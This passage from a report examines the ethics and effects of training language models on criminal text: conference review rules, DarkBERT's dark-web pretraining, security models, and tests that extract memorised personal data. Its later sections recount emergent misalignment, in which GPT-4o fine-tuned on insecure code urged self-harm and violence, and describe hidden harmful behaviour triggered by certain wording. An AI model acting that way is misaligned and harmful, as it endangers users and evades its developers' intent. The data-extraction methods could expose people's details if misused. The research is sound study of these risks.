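USENIX first required an ethics discussion in every submission in 2025. For 2026, USENIX asked for an appendix of up to one page and allowed the chairs to reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Authors could justify a different approach, but the standard analysis had four steps:

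1. Stakeholders. Authors identify everyone whom the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself. They consider the effects of the work and the effects of publishing it separately.
2. Impacts. Authors apply ethical principles, with Menlo's four as a starting point, and look for two kinds of harm. One is tangible, such as losing money or seeing disturbing material. The other is a violation of rights, which may occur without any tangible damage, as when researchers study data that people expected to remain private.
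3. Mitigations. Authors describe what they did to reduce each harm, and also disclose the harms that remain.
4. Decisions. Authors explain why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

The decision about training a model may differ from the decision about publishing it. A team might reasonably train a malware generator on an isolated computer to measure what such models can do, then decide to publish only the measurements. USENIX told authors and reviewers that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once it is complete.

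Ethical principles can also conflict. A study of a stolen database may promise large public benefits while violating the privacy of the people in it. USENIX asked authors to explain how they chose between such considerations and to justify any assumptions about how likely each outcome was, but it did not say which consideration should prevail.

USENIX said that a university board's approval would form only part of the analysis, because boards cannot be expected to understand security research well or to know the field's customs. This applies the lesson of the Linux case, in which people stopped discussing the ethics too early because of the board's finding.

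USENIX likewise rejected the argument that a procedure is acceptable because an earlier paper used it. Small differences between projects can change the ethical conclusion, and so can new knowledge. The field may learn little from repeating an experiment that was once highly informative. PassGAN, for example, helped establish that a neural network could learn to guess passwords by training on leaked ones. A team that releases another password guesser cannot claim the same benefit, but attackers may still find the new model useful.

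USENIX also required teams to explain how they protected their own members, for instance from distressing hate speech, and to show that junior researchers were free to make the choices that were right for them. It considers it unethical for a team to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then write about how others might avoid it.

### Sharing artifacts by default

The same conference required authors to share their artifacts (the code, datasets, models and other materials behind a paper). USENIX expected these to be available at submission so that reviewers could use them. A second one-page appendix had to list each artifact and explain any omission. Acceptable reasons included licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied, and the risk that attackers would use a method before defences were in place.

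Under USENIX's rules for artifacts, authors who could not convince reviewers that they had good reason to withhold material had to share it or lose their place at the conference. For sensitive items, USENIX recommended restricted-access repositories that store files permanently but let the owners approve each request. If authors restricted access to a harmless artifact, USENIX would withdraw its acceptance of the paper.

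Sharing by default is a sound rule for most security research, which has suffered from secret data and results that nobody could check, but it is harder to apply to a model that generates attacks. Authors must justify both publishing the work, under the ethics analysis, and withholding any artifacts, under the artifact rule. A team can use its ethics appendix to support the case for withholding in its artifact appendix, but it has to convince reviewers who may want the weights to test the paper's claims.

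The artifact rule also makes it difficult to withdraw a model after release. USENIX accepted a paper on condition that its shared artifacts stayed publicly available. If outsiders later discovered that a model revealed forum members' names, the team would have good reason to withdraw the weights, but that would break the condition. Authors who are unsure about a model are therefore safer starting with restricted access, because they can widen it later.

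### The 2027 rules and other conferences

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026, revised in July) makes the ethics appendix optional but strongly encouraged for 2027. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject papers on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established research methods to need only limited analysis, so authors and reviewers can concentrate on projects with new or substantial risks. The appendix on artifacts remains compulsory, so even a paper that doesn't discuss ethics must explain why a dataset or model is unavailable.

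The 2027 rules make it easier to review a dangerous model without publishing it, because authors can give reviewers an artifact in confidence and state that they will not release it publicly. To protect everyone's anonymity, authors must use links that do not track who opens them. If a link to a malware generator leaked, the authors could not tell who had downloaded it. A team with a particularly dangerous model might do better to ask the chairs for another arrangement, such as letting reviewers prompt the model without receiving its weights.

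Other security conferences are less demanding. In 2026, ACM CCS required an ethics section only from papers that raised concerns, such as those involving human subjects, user data or real vulnerabilities. It described an ethics board's approval as neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. Authors also had to account for their artifacts, and CCS encouraged those who could not share everything to offer partial, synthetic or redacted versions. IEEE S&P strongly encouraged artifact sharing for accepted papers in 2026 but, unlike USENIX, did not require it.

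Machine-learning conferences developed their own rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest, required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it the next year with a checklist. By 2025 the checklist included a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, with language models and scraped datasets as examples. Authors could answer no without having their paper automatically rejected, and they generally did not have to release their code. ICLR had a code of ethics and an optional ethics statement, while the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required an impact statement.

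The NeurIPS question applies more directly to a model trained on malicious data than anything in the USENIX ethics analysis, because it concerns the release of the model itself. The USENIX analysis is more useful for identifying who might be harmed. A team could benefit from completing both, wherever it plans to publish.

### A generator trained on crime-forum posts

Suppose a university team has a licensed archive of crime-forum posts and fine-tunes a language model to write realistic imitations. The team hopes other researchers will train detection tools on the imitations without access to the archive.

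Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, offer a list of people to consider. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or whose data it uses, from indirect ones, who feel its consequences later. In their general list, people in a dataset are direct stakeholders and adversaries are indirect. A forum member can be both, with a claim to privacy and perhaps also an interest in misusing the model. An analysis of this project might begin as follows:

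| Stakeholder | Risk from building the model | Risk from publishing it | Possible safeguard | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | The team uses their posts without consent | The model repeats identifying details | Remove names and addresses; try to extract them from the model | Distinctive wording may still identify someone |
| Victims named in posts | The team processes details that criminals exposed | The model spreads those details further | Filter them out before training | Filters miss some details |
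| Targets of fraud | Little, if the model stays on an isolated system | Criminals produce convincing messages more cheaply | Withhold the weights and screen any sample posts | Others may copy the method |
| The research team | Members read abusive posts | Forum members retaliate | Limit exposure, let people opt out, and plan for harassment | Some distress or risk persists |
| Other researchers | None | They build tools on unrealistic imitations | Test the imitations against real posts | Criminal language changes over time |

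The team then has to decide whether to build the model. The committee that investigated the Linux study asked whether another method could have produced the same knowledge with less harm, and the question applies here too. If most researchers can obtain the original archive under licence, the imitations add little. The case for building the model is stronger if many universities refuse to sign the licence, or if the imitations could replace posts that are too sensitive to share.

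Consent is a harder problem. After weighing harms against benefits, a team might accept covert research on offenders, as criminologists sometimes do. That reasoning does not extend to the victims, who did nothing to invite the study and gain little from it. The team should therefore remove victims' details before training, even if this makes the model's imitations less realistic.

The team should decide whether to publish only after it has results. It could train one detector on real posts and another on imitations, then test both on real posts that neither has seen. If the detector trained on imitations performs much worse, the model lacks its main benefit and the team has little reason to release it. If that detector performs nearly as well, the team could release a screened set of imitations instead of the model, which would still serve the stated purpose. The paper's artifact appendix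 would explain why the weights were missing and offer reviewers a confidential way to test them.

This analysis would fit on a page, but the team has to gather the facts it depends on, such as how often the model repeats personal details. An ethics board might have asked about the forum members and the victims, but would have been less likely to ask about the targets of fraud.

### Whether ethics statements become a formality

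Critics argue that compulsory statements teach researchers to produce acceptable wording without thinking about their work. There is some evidence for this. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. ICML has supplied a stock sentence for authors to use, stating that the work may have many consequences but none that need highlighting.

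Strict enforcement also caused resentment. According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX Security '25 rejected more than 20 per cent of first-round submissions, mainly because they lacked an ethics section. One conference chair said of the requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". A senior researcher compared it to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords.

More than half of the 20 researchers interviewed said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference. Another said the worst problems arise in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to them. Those authors are unlikely to write an ethics section if it is optional.

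Hantke and colleagues conclude that the ethics section should remain compulsory, with a short checklist for authors who believe they have nothing to discuss. One of them, Ben Stock, co-chaired USENIX Security '26 and so helped to run the system they recommend keeping. Their evidence is also self-reported by researchers. Testing whether the requirement improves conduct would require comparing what teams collected, trained or released before and after it was introduced.

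The objection that ethics statements are a formality applies most to papers with little to report, such as a mathematical proof. It is weaker for research on malicious data, where a statement can contain claims that reviewers can check, such as how many names the team recovered when it tried to extract them from the model. A sentence saying only that the team considered misuse gives reviewers no such evidence.

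The 2027 USENIX rules may spare researchers who write proofs from including an ethics appendix, but they may also miss some risky models. Fine-tuning and malware research are both established, so a team that combines them could sincerely consider its project routine and leave out the appendix. A narrower rule would avoid this by requiring the appendix from anyone who trains a model on stolen data or builds one that can generate attacks.

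## Building defensive models from criminal text

A team whose project passes ethical review still has to decide which criminal text to collect, what to remove from it and who may use the finished model. A well-documented example is DarkBERT, a 2023 model that the South Korean security company S2W built with the university KAIST to help analysts find threats on the dark web. In *DarkBERT*, Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) argue that people write differently on the dark web, so a model trained on Wikipedia and books may misread what they write.

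One example is a listing for a Dutch ecstasy pill stamped with the logo of the fashion label Philipp Plein. When the researchers hid the drug's name in the title, DarkBERT suggested words such as "pills" and "oxy". A model trained on Reddit posts about drugs suggested occupations such as "singer" and "sculptor", probably because "Dutch" often comes before a profession on the ordinary web.

### From crawl to training text

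The team took its first addresses from Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, and from public lists, then followed links from page to page. Its crawler stored only text, to avoid illegal images. The team kept pages in English, the language of about 90 per cent of dark-web text, and collected about 6.1 million of them.

The researchers then dropped pages shorter than 500 characters, which were mostly error messages and login screens, and pages longer than 10,000, which were mostly keyword lists and repeated strings. A classifier sorted the remaining 5.43 million pages into nine subjects. Pornography made up 41.7 per cent, while gambling and weapons made up less than 1 per cent each. To keep a few subjects from dominating, they deleted pages at random from the largest ones. They also removed duplicates, which left 1.73 million pages, or 5.83 gigabytes.

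The published sizes are consistent with limiting each subject to about one gigabyte and then removing duplicates. About three-quarters of the hacking text was duplicated, so only 243 megabytes remained, or 4 per cent of the total, compared with 971 megabytes of pornography. Removing duplicates before applying the limit would probably have kept more of the hacking text, which a security model needs most.

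Keeping the pornography also risked including illegal written material about child abuse, and the paper describes no filter for such material. The team wanted DarkBERT to recognise every common subject on the dark web, but a model meant only for tracking hackers could be trained without pornography.

Finally, the researchers replaced identifiers with placeholders that give only their type. They masked email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses and the addresses of three cryptocurrencies. They also masked any unbroken string of 38 or more characters, since most of these were hashes, file names or similar noise, and some were pieces of executable programs. With placeholders, the model can still learn that sales pages often contain a Bitcoin address without learning whose it is.

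To save computing time and keep a general knowledge of English, the team started from RoBERTa, an existing model, and continued its pretraining on the dark-web text. RoBERTa learns by filling gaps. The training program hides some of the tokens in a passage and adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σ_{t∈M} log p_θ(xₜ | x̃),

where M is the set of hidden positions, xₜ is the token that belongs at position t, and x̃ is the passage with those tokens hidden. Training took about 15 days.

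DarkBERT is an encoder, a model that converts a passage into numbers for a classifier to use. It can suggest a missing word but is poorly suited to writing whole messages, so it would be little help to a fraudster who wanted a scam email. Some people expected a chatbot, including Joelprakash04, who asked for help in the Hugging Face discussion *Can I Chat With DarkBERT* after failing to hold a conversation with it.

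### Results on small and large test sets

Jin and colleagues tested DarkBERT mainly as a classifier, against RoBERTa and an older general model, BERT. They reported the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, and R is recall, the share of relevant items that the model finds. In each test they divided the data into five or ten parts, trained on all but one, tested on the part left out, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The table gives F1 as a percentage for the masked version of DarkBERT and the better of two versions of BERT, all reading masked text.

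| Task | Data | DarkBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pages by subject (CoDA dataset) | 8,855 pages in ten categories | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Finding ransomware leak sites | 105 leak pages and 679 others | 84.1 | 44.3 | 70.8 |
| Finding noteworthy forum threads | 249 noteworthy threads and 1,624 others | 54.2 | 18.7 | 28.8 |

The page-sorting result is the most reliable because it is based on the most data, and it shows the smallest benefit. General models could already distinguish drug markets from gambling sites. The margin was similar on a second dataset, DUTA, where DarkBERT scored 80.0 and RoBERTa scored 78.6.

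Ransomware gangs run leak sites to publish files stolen from companies that refuse to pay. The DarkBERT team collected pages from 54 gangs' sites over two years and tested whether models could distinguish them from pages on similar subjects, which made the task harder. DarkBERT found about 89 of the 105 leak pages, some 14 more than BERT. The team took up to three pages from each gang and does not mention preventing one gang's pages from appearing in both the training and test data, so the models may have learned to recognise particular gangs' sites.

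DarkBERT also wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the pages without leaks. At that rate, an analyst scanning a million such pages would get more than 20,000 false alarms, although a random sample of the dark web might be easier to classify than the test pages.

For the forum test, two analysts from a threat-intelligence company labelled threads from RaidForums, a large hacking forum. They counted a thread as noteworthy if it shared confidential company or personal data, or distributed serious malware or vulnerabilities. On 150 threads they both labelled, their agreement was 0.704, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DarkBERT found about 112 of the 249 noteworthy threads, compared with about 51 for BERT. Because DarkBERT still missed more than half, it could help analysts decide what to read first but could not replace them.

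RoBERTa's low scores on the two smaller tasks are suspicious because it sorted pages better than BERT did. Both models lacked dark-web vocabulary, so that would not easily explain why RoBERTa fell so far behind BERT on the smaller tasks. RoBERTa may have trained badly on so few examples, in which case the criminal text contributed less than the comparison suggests.

Another test had the models suggest words related to drug names. DarkBERT got 60 per cent of its top ten suggestions right, against 40 per cent for the Reddit model, but 42 per cent of its top 50, against 52 per cent. The answer key was based mainly on ordinary web usage and omitted some dark-web slang, such as "Tesla" for a type of pill, so the test may have undercounted DarkBERT's correct answers.

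### What masking cost

The team also trained a version of DarkBERT on the unmasked text. On CoDA, the masked version scored 94.29 and the unmasked one 94.25. On DUTA, they scored 79.98 and 80.01. Masking the training text made almost no difference to the scores, but this test could hardly have shown a benefit from real identifiers, because the researchers had masked the test pages for both versions.

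The other two tasks are more informative because the unmasked model was given unmasked pages. It scored 80.0 on leak sites, four points below the masked version, and 52.9 on forum threads, about one point below. Jin and colleagues suggest that long strings and cryptocurrency addresses interfere with the model's performance on leak sites. They had expected masking to remove useful clues from forum threads, such as the web address of a well-known victim, but it did no measurable harm. With so few examples, the small differences could be due to chance.

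These results support masking by default. A team that wants to train on real identifiers should have to show that its task needs them. Some tasks may need them, such as linking two accounts through a shared email address, but a database search can find that link without training a language model on the address.

Masking does not make the text anonymous. The published list of masks does not include names, usernames, home addresses or passwords, which a program that searches for fixed patterns would struggle to find. The team says that extensive testing recovered no sensitive information from the model trained on masked text, but gives no figures. It also concedes that more sophisticated extraction methods might succeed.

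### Access to DarkBERT

Jin and colleagues planned to release the masked model and the datasets they had made for their tests, but to withhold the training text. They used the unmasked model only for evaluation. In comments on the paper's Hugging Face page, *DarkBERT* (2023), one author said the team was preparing a consent form to restrict the model to academic research, and later posted a link for requesting access. The company S2W's announcement, *AI Language Model Specialized in Darkweb (DarkBERT)* (2023), also described the model as available on request.

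Applicants seem to have had mixed success. One asked to apply again after giving an email address from outside their institution, and the author agreed. In another Hugging Face discussion, *darkBERT*, the user hamirii reported getting access, while a second user had tried and failed.

The model's page lists a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. On its own, that licence lets recipients share copies with anyone for non-commercial purposes, so the restriction to academics depends on the access form.

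Withholding the training text was the strongest protection for people named on the pages, though it also prevents outsiders from checking how well the masks worked. Restricting the model to academic research is harder to justify on defensive grounds. It excludes security teams at hospitals and companies, which might benefit from early warning of a leak, while S2W can use the model in its own work.

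### Security models trained mostly on defenders' text

Several later security models learned mainly from material that defenders had written or that was already on the public web:

- Primus comes from the security company Trend Micro. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Primus*, used a classifier to select 2.57 billion tokens of security text from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of public web pages. They added 191 million tokens from chosen sources, including intelligence that the company's experts had gathered partly from underground forums and from honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks. The cleaning steps they list for these sources deal with quality and duplication, not personal details. They released the data and the models under licences that allow commercial use.
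- Foundation-Sec-8B comes from the networking company Cisco. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, crawled the web outward from security sites and used a classifier to discard irrelevant pages. They also removed duplicates and personal information, and reduced four tebibytes of raw data to 25 gibibytes, or about 5.1 billion tokens. They name no crime forum among their sources. Cisco released the weights but kept the dataset private.
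- SecureBERT 2.0, also from Cisco, is an encoder like DarkBERT. Aghaei, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *SecureBERT 2.0*, trained it on 13.6 billion tokens of text, including security reports, vulnerability advisories, books and web pages, and on 53 million tokens of code. They list no crime-forum or dark-web source. They removed near-duplicates partly to reduce memorisation.
- RedSage is an academic model. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *RedSage*, filtered about 11.7 billion tokens from FineWeb and added public guides to security tools and hacking techniques. They relied largely on FineWeb's earlier removal of personal information. They undertook to release the models, code and data, apart from copyrighted material they had no permission to share.

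Avoiding criminal sources reduces privacy and legal problems but does not make a model harmless. RedSage's training data includes 38,870 conversations about offensive skills, which its developers generated from public hacking tutorials and similar material. They acknowledge that this knowledge could be misused. A model trained on public text can therefore pose a greater risk of misuse than DarkBERT, which was trained on criminal text but cannot easily write instructions.

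Of these four models, only Primus has a stated link to crime forums. Its developers tested how much each part of the data contributed by adding up the scores on seven security tests, subtracting the one that measures error. Training on the chosen sources alone raised the total by 2.1 per cent, on the FineWeb text alone by 11.5 per cent, and on both by 15.9 per cent, so most of the benefit came from ordinary web pages.

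This does not show that the forum intelligence was useless. The FineWeb portion was about 13 times as large, and Yu and colleagues did not test the forum material separately or report how much of it there was. Of the roughly 100 million tokens their experts contributed, 98 million described vulnerabilities, a subject that public databases cover well. The tests also measured general security knowledge, such as identifying the type of flaw behind a vulnerability, so understanding criminals' slang would not raise a model's score.

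Specialised models have not always kept up with general ones, even on that kind of knowledge. Kassianik and colleagues found that Foundation-Sec-8B correctly identified the type of flaw in 72.0 per cent of cases, compared with 63.0 per cent for the general model it was built from and 65.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On a broader security test, however, it scored slightly below the model it was built from.

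A year later, Suryanto and colleagues compared models on several established security tests. Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size, averaged 75.7 per cent, slightly above Foundation-Sec-8B's 75.4 and well above the 71.7 of the better Primus model. RedSage, which they built from Qwen3, reached 81.3. But Qwen3-32B, a larger general model, scored 82.3, and GPT-5 scored 86.3. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5. A specialised model can still be the best of its size, but its lead over general models may not last.

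### Newer models on criminal text

Researchers have to test models on criminal text to find out whether DarkBERT's training still helps. *A Language Model-Driven Semi-Supervised Ensemble Framework for Illicit Market Detection* (Yazdanjue, Rakhshaninejad and colleagues, 2025) compared DarkBERT with five general encoders at recognising sales of drugs, weapons and stolen login details. On the paper's relabelled version of CoDA, DarkBERT had an F1 score of 93.0 per cent, and the best general encoder, BigBird, had 90.6. On a mixed set of pages from the dark web, Telegram, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin, the scores were 87.0 and 83.9.

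DarkBERT's training was thus still useful two years later, but the comparison left out RoBERTa, the model DarkBERT started from, so it cannot isolate the effect of the dark-web text. The researchers' own system did better, scoring 94.4 per cent on CoDA and 93.5 on the mixed set. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent general encoder that had scored only 80.9 on the mixed set by itself, and combined it with facts about each page, such as its layout and whether it contained email or Bitcoin addresses.

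Their system also learned from criminal text, so defenders may still need such text, but the result suggests that they may not need a crawl of millions of pages. The researchers used a set of labelled documents and 20,000 unlabelled ones. The system's F1 score on the mixed set rose from 49 per cent with a twentieth of the labelled data to 76 per cent with a quarter and 93 per cent with all of it. A team with limited time may gain more from carefully labelling a few thousand pages than from collecting another million.

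General chat models may not need a criminal training set. In *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)*, Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 plain-language questions about more than 700 daily conversations from three crime forums. One question was whether someone was selling access to a company's network. Two human coders checked the answers and found 96.2 per cent correct on average. For sales of network access, precision was 96.1 per cent and recall was 95.2 per cent.

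GPT-3.5 did worse when the question was vague. It missed 33 of the 102 conversations that involved threats to critical infrastructure, partly because the term is hard to define. It also tended to label a conversation as geopolitical whenever someone mentioned a country. Analysts can often correct such errors by rewording the question, which is much quicker than retraining a model.

These scores are far above DarkBERT's on noteworthy threads, but they are not directly comparable because the forums, questions and labels were different. The researchers also added conversations so that each answer occurred at least 50 times, which made rare threats more common in the sample than they are on the forums. Several of the researchers worked for Flare, a company that monitors such forums. Even so, GPT-3.5 was already available when Jin and colleagues published DarkBERT, and later general models are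 much more capable.

Other researchers have since used general models for the same kind of work. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) describes a study of a forum with about 3.5 million posts, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified the opening posts of threads as benign, grey or criminal. Four researchers labelled 100 posts by hand to check the model's classifications.

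### Whether training on criminal text is still justified

There was a reasonable defensive case for DarkBERT in 2023. The encoders then in common use did worse on dark-web pages, and its developers reduced the risk by masking identifiers and withholding the text. The case for repeating the project today is weaker because a general model can read a criminal post and answer questions about it without first being trained on such posts.

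There are still several reasons why a team might want its own model:

- Confidentiality: using a commercial model usually means sending forum posts, including victims' details, to another company. Suryanto and colleagues built RedSage partly to avoid this. However, a team can also run a general open-weights model on its own computers.
- Cost: a small encoder can scan millions of pages cheaply. A team could use a general model to label a sample, then train a small classifier on the labels, as Kassianik and colleagues did with 26,000 documents for their relevance filter. This still involves training on criminal text, but far less of it, and the classifier produces only labels.
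- Refusals: Kassianik and colleagues list commercial models' safety restrictions among the obstacles that security professionals face. Companies can relax these for approved users. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) cites GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted-access OpenAI model, as highly capable at authorised security work, but points out that such releases give other developers no data to build on.
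- Unfamiliar language: general models may misread new slang or less common languages. DarkBERT's results do not show whether criminal training text would help with other languages, because the team used only English pages.

Each of these reasons can justify running a model locally or training a small classifier. Only unfamiliar language clearly justifies further pretraining on a large collection of criminal text, and even then a team could first try giving a general model a glossary of the slang.

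The studies described here do not settle the matter because none compares three systems on the same forum posts: a current general model with written instructions, an open-weights model fine-tuned on a modest set of labelled posts, and the same open-weights model after further pretraining on criminal text. The posts used in such a test should be newer than any of the training data and come from forums that the models have not seen. They should also include several hundred serious threats, so that the result does not depend on a handful of posts.

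DarkBERT's extra pretraining improved F1 on CoDA by only one point over RoBERTa, and a gain that small would hardly justify collecting and keeping 1.7 million pages of criminal text. But DarkBERT also found twice as many serious threats as BERT on RaidForums, which might well justify it.

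## What malicious training data does to a model

DarkBERT's developers judged it mainly by how well it classified pages and found threats. Scores like these can miss other effects of malicious training data. A model may retain personal details, start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, or acquire knowledge its developer later wants to suppress, and each of these effects calls for different precautions.

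### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers test for memorisation by trying to recover training text from a finished model. In one common test, they give the model the words that came just before a person's name in the training data and see whether it supplies the name. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, count a string s of N tokens as extractable if

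s = argmax f_θ(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ of N tokens,

where c is the preceding text and f_θ(s′ | c) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the continuation s′. In other words, the true name has to be the model's most probable continuation.

The test assumes that the attacker already has part of the training text. This is realistic for crime forums, because many people may have copies of the same posts. A model can guess a common name correctly without having memorised it, so a careful study runs the same test on the model from before fine-tuning or uses another control.

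*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger, when the data repeats a passage more often, and when the prompt is longer. Two later papers measured the effect of size in Pythia, a family of open models that differ only in size. With one style of prompt, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) recovered one genuine email address per run from a model with 70 million parameters and 263 from a model with 1.4 billion. *Leak It* (2026) tested Pythia models on the same 500 training documents and found that leakage of real identifiers tripled between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, after discounting cases that a control could explain.

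Removing duplicates, as SecureBERT 2.0's developers did, may help less than they hoped. In *Leak It*, a standard Pythia model leaked identifiers from 12.8 per cent of documents, and one trained on deduplicated data leaked them from 14.0 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a test on 500 documents could also have missed a small benefit.

### Personal data in fine-tuned models

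Most teams that work with malicious data fine-tune an existing model, and the effects of size and repetition are less regular in fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. The reports included patients' names, but the task was to write a follow-up plan for each patient, which didn't require reproducing the names.

How often a name appeared in the reports explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the researchers recovered it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold, which made each training update larger. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

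Fine-tuning also affected small and large models differently. When the prompt included the first letter of the name, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave the correct name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, although both counts covered only 15 different names. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the count fell from 83 to 48. A team therefore cannot predict leakage from a model's size alone, and a test on a small version doesn't show that a larger one is safe.

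An attacker may want one particular person's details. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added invented identities to real medical and legal questions from Reddit and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the resulting conversations. They then tried to recover each person's city, email address and date of birth. The table shows how often the correct answer was among their 50 best guesses in the medical test.

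| What the attacker knows | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 15.7% | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| The name and a short summary of the case | 19.9% | 21.0% | 0.6% |
| The full record with personal details removed | 23.5% | 19.9% | 2.5% |

Some of these guesses would have succeeded without any memorisation, because email addresses often contain a name and many people live in the same large cities. In the medical test, fine-tuning itself raised the success rate for email addresses by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points when the attacker had five guesses. The identities were invented and the model was trained to include them in its answers, so the rates for forum posts could be higher or lower.

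The attack also requires the probability the model gives each token. A company can withhold these from users of an online service, but anyone who downloads the weights can calculate them.

### Masking and its limits

These results support masking identifiers before training, because a model cannot memorise an email address that is not in its training data. Szep and colleagues also compared four methods for limiting memorisation during or after training. Differential privacy limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise to the updates. On the hospital reports, it reduced one measure of leakage by more than 60 per cent, the best result of the four, but training was unstable. Two methods applied after fine-tuning gave more consistent results. One makes the model unlearn a sample of names, and the other trains it to prefer masked text over unmasked text.

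Masking leaves some clues to a person's identity. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing identifiers reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but does not necessarily end it. It distinguishes redaction from rewriting a text to remove distinctive circumstances. A forum member who describes an unusual job and a recent arrest may be recognisable without a name, and masks like DarkBERT's leave such descriptions in place.

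A team should therefore mask the data and then try to extract what remains from the exact model it plans to share. The attacker in this test should have a masked copy of the training text, since a real attacker could get something close to it from a licensed archive or an old copy of the forum.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could change its answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. Their dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaw.

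*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on this data, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with its developers' intentions, and here the harmful behaviour emerged even though the training data contained no examples of it.

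The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how widespread the change was.

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to look for the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users openly ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset led to broadly harmful answers. The researchers suggested that an open request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, whereas writing it unasked implies malice.

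*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that stating a legitimate purpose in every training example is not a reliable safeguard. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the teaching dataset gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were harmful when the same questions were surrounded by wording like that of the teaching requests. Models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers with or without that wording. GPT-4o was much less affected by the teaching dataset, with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

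Adding harmless data concealed the problem in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to ordinary questions were harmful. But when they told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent. It was still 22.3 per cent when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code.

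### Replications in other models

Training on insecure code does not make every model more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each twice on secure code and twice on insecure code. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three more did so in one run. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code had the effect only in versions specialised for programming. That pattern may not always hold, because Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect in one run of a general Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

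Researchers also disagree about whether model size matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found a stronger effect in larger models, and a consistent one only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in eight open models and 13 datasets, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, below the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect.

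The scoring method can considerably change the measured rate of harmful answers. Researchers usually ask another language model to rate each answer, then count those below a certain score as harmful. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the measured rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on two odd but harmless datasets. The rate was 5.88 per cent after training on unpopular tastes in art and 4.52 per cent after training on toilet humour.

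A rate of about 5 per cent after training on malware would therefore not show that the malice in the data was responsible, because strange data of any kind might have had the same effect. The comparison with secure code in the original experiment partly addresses this objection, because it used the same requests and changed only the answers.

A single rate can also miss a change. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 400 test items for each. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data and calculated

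Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

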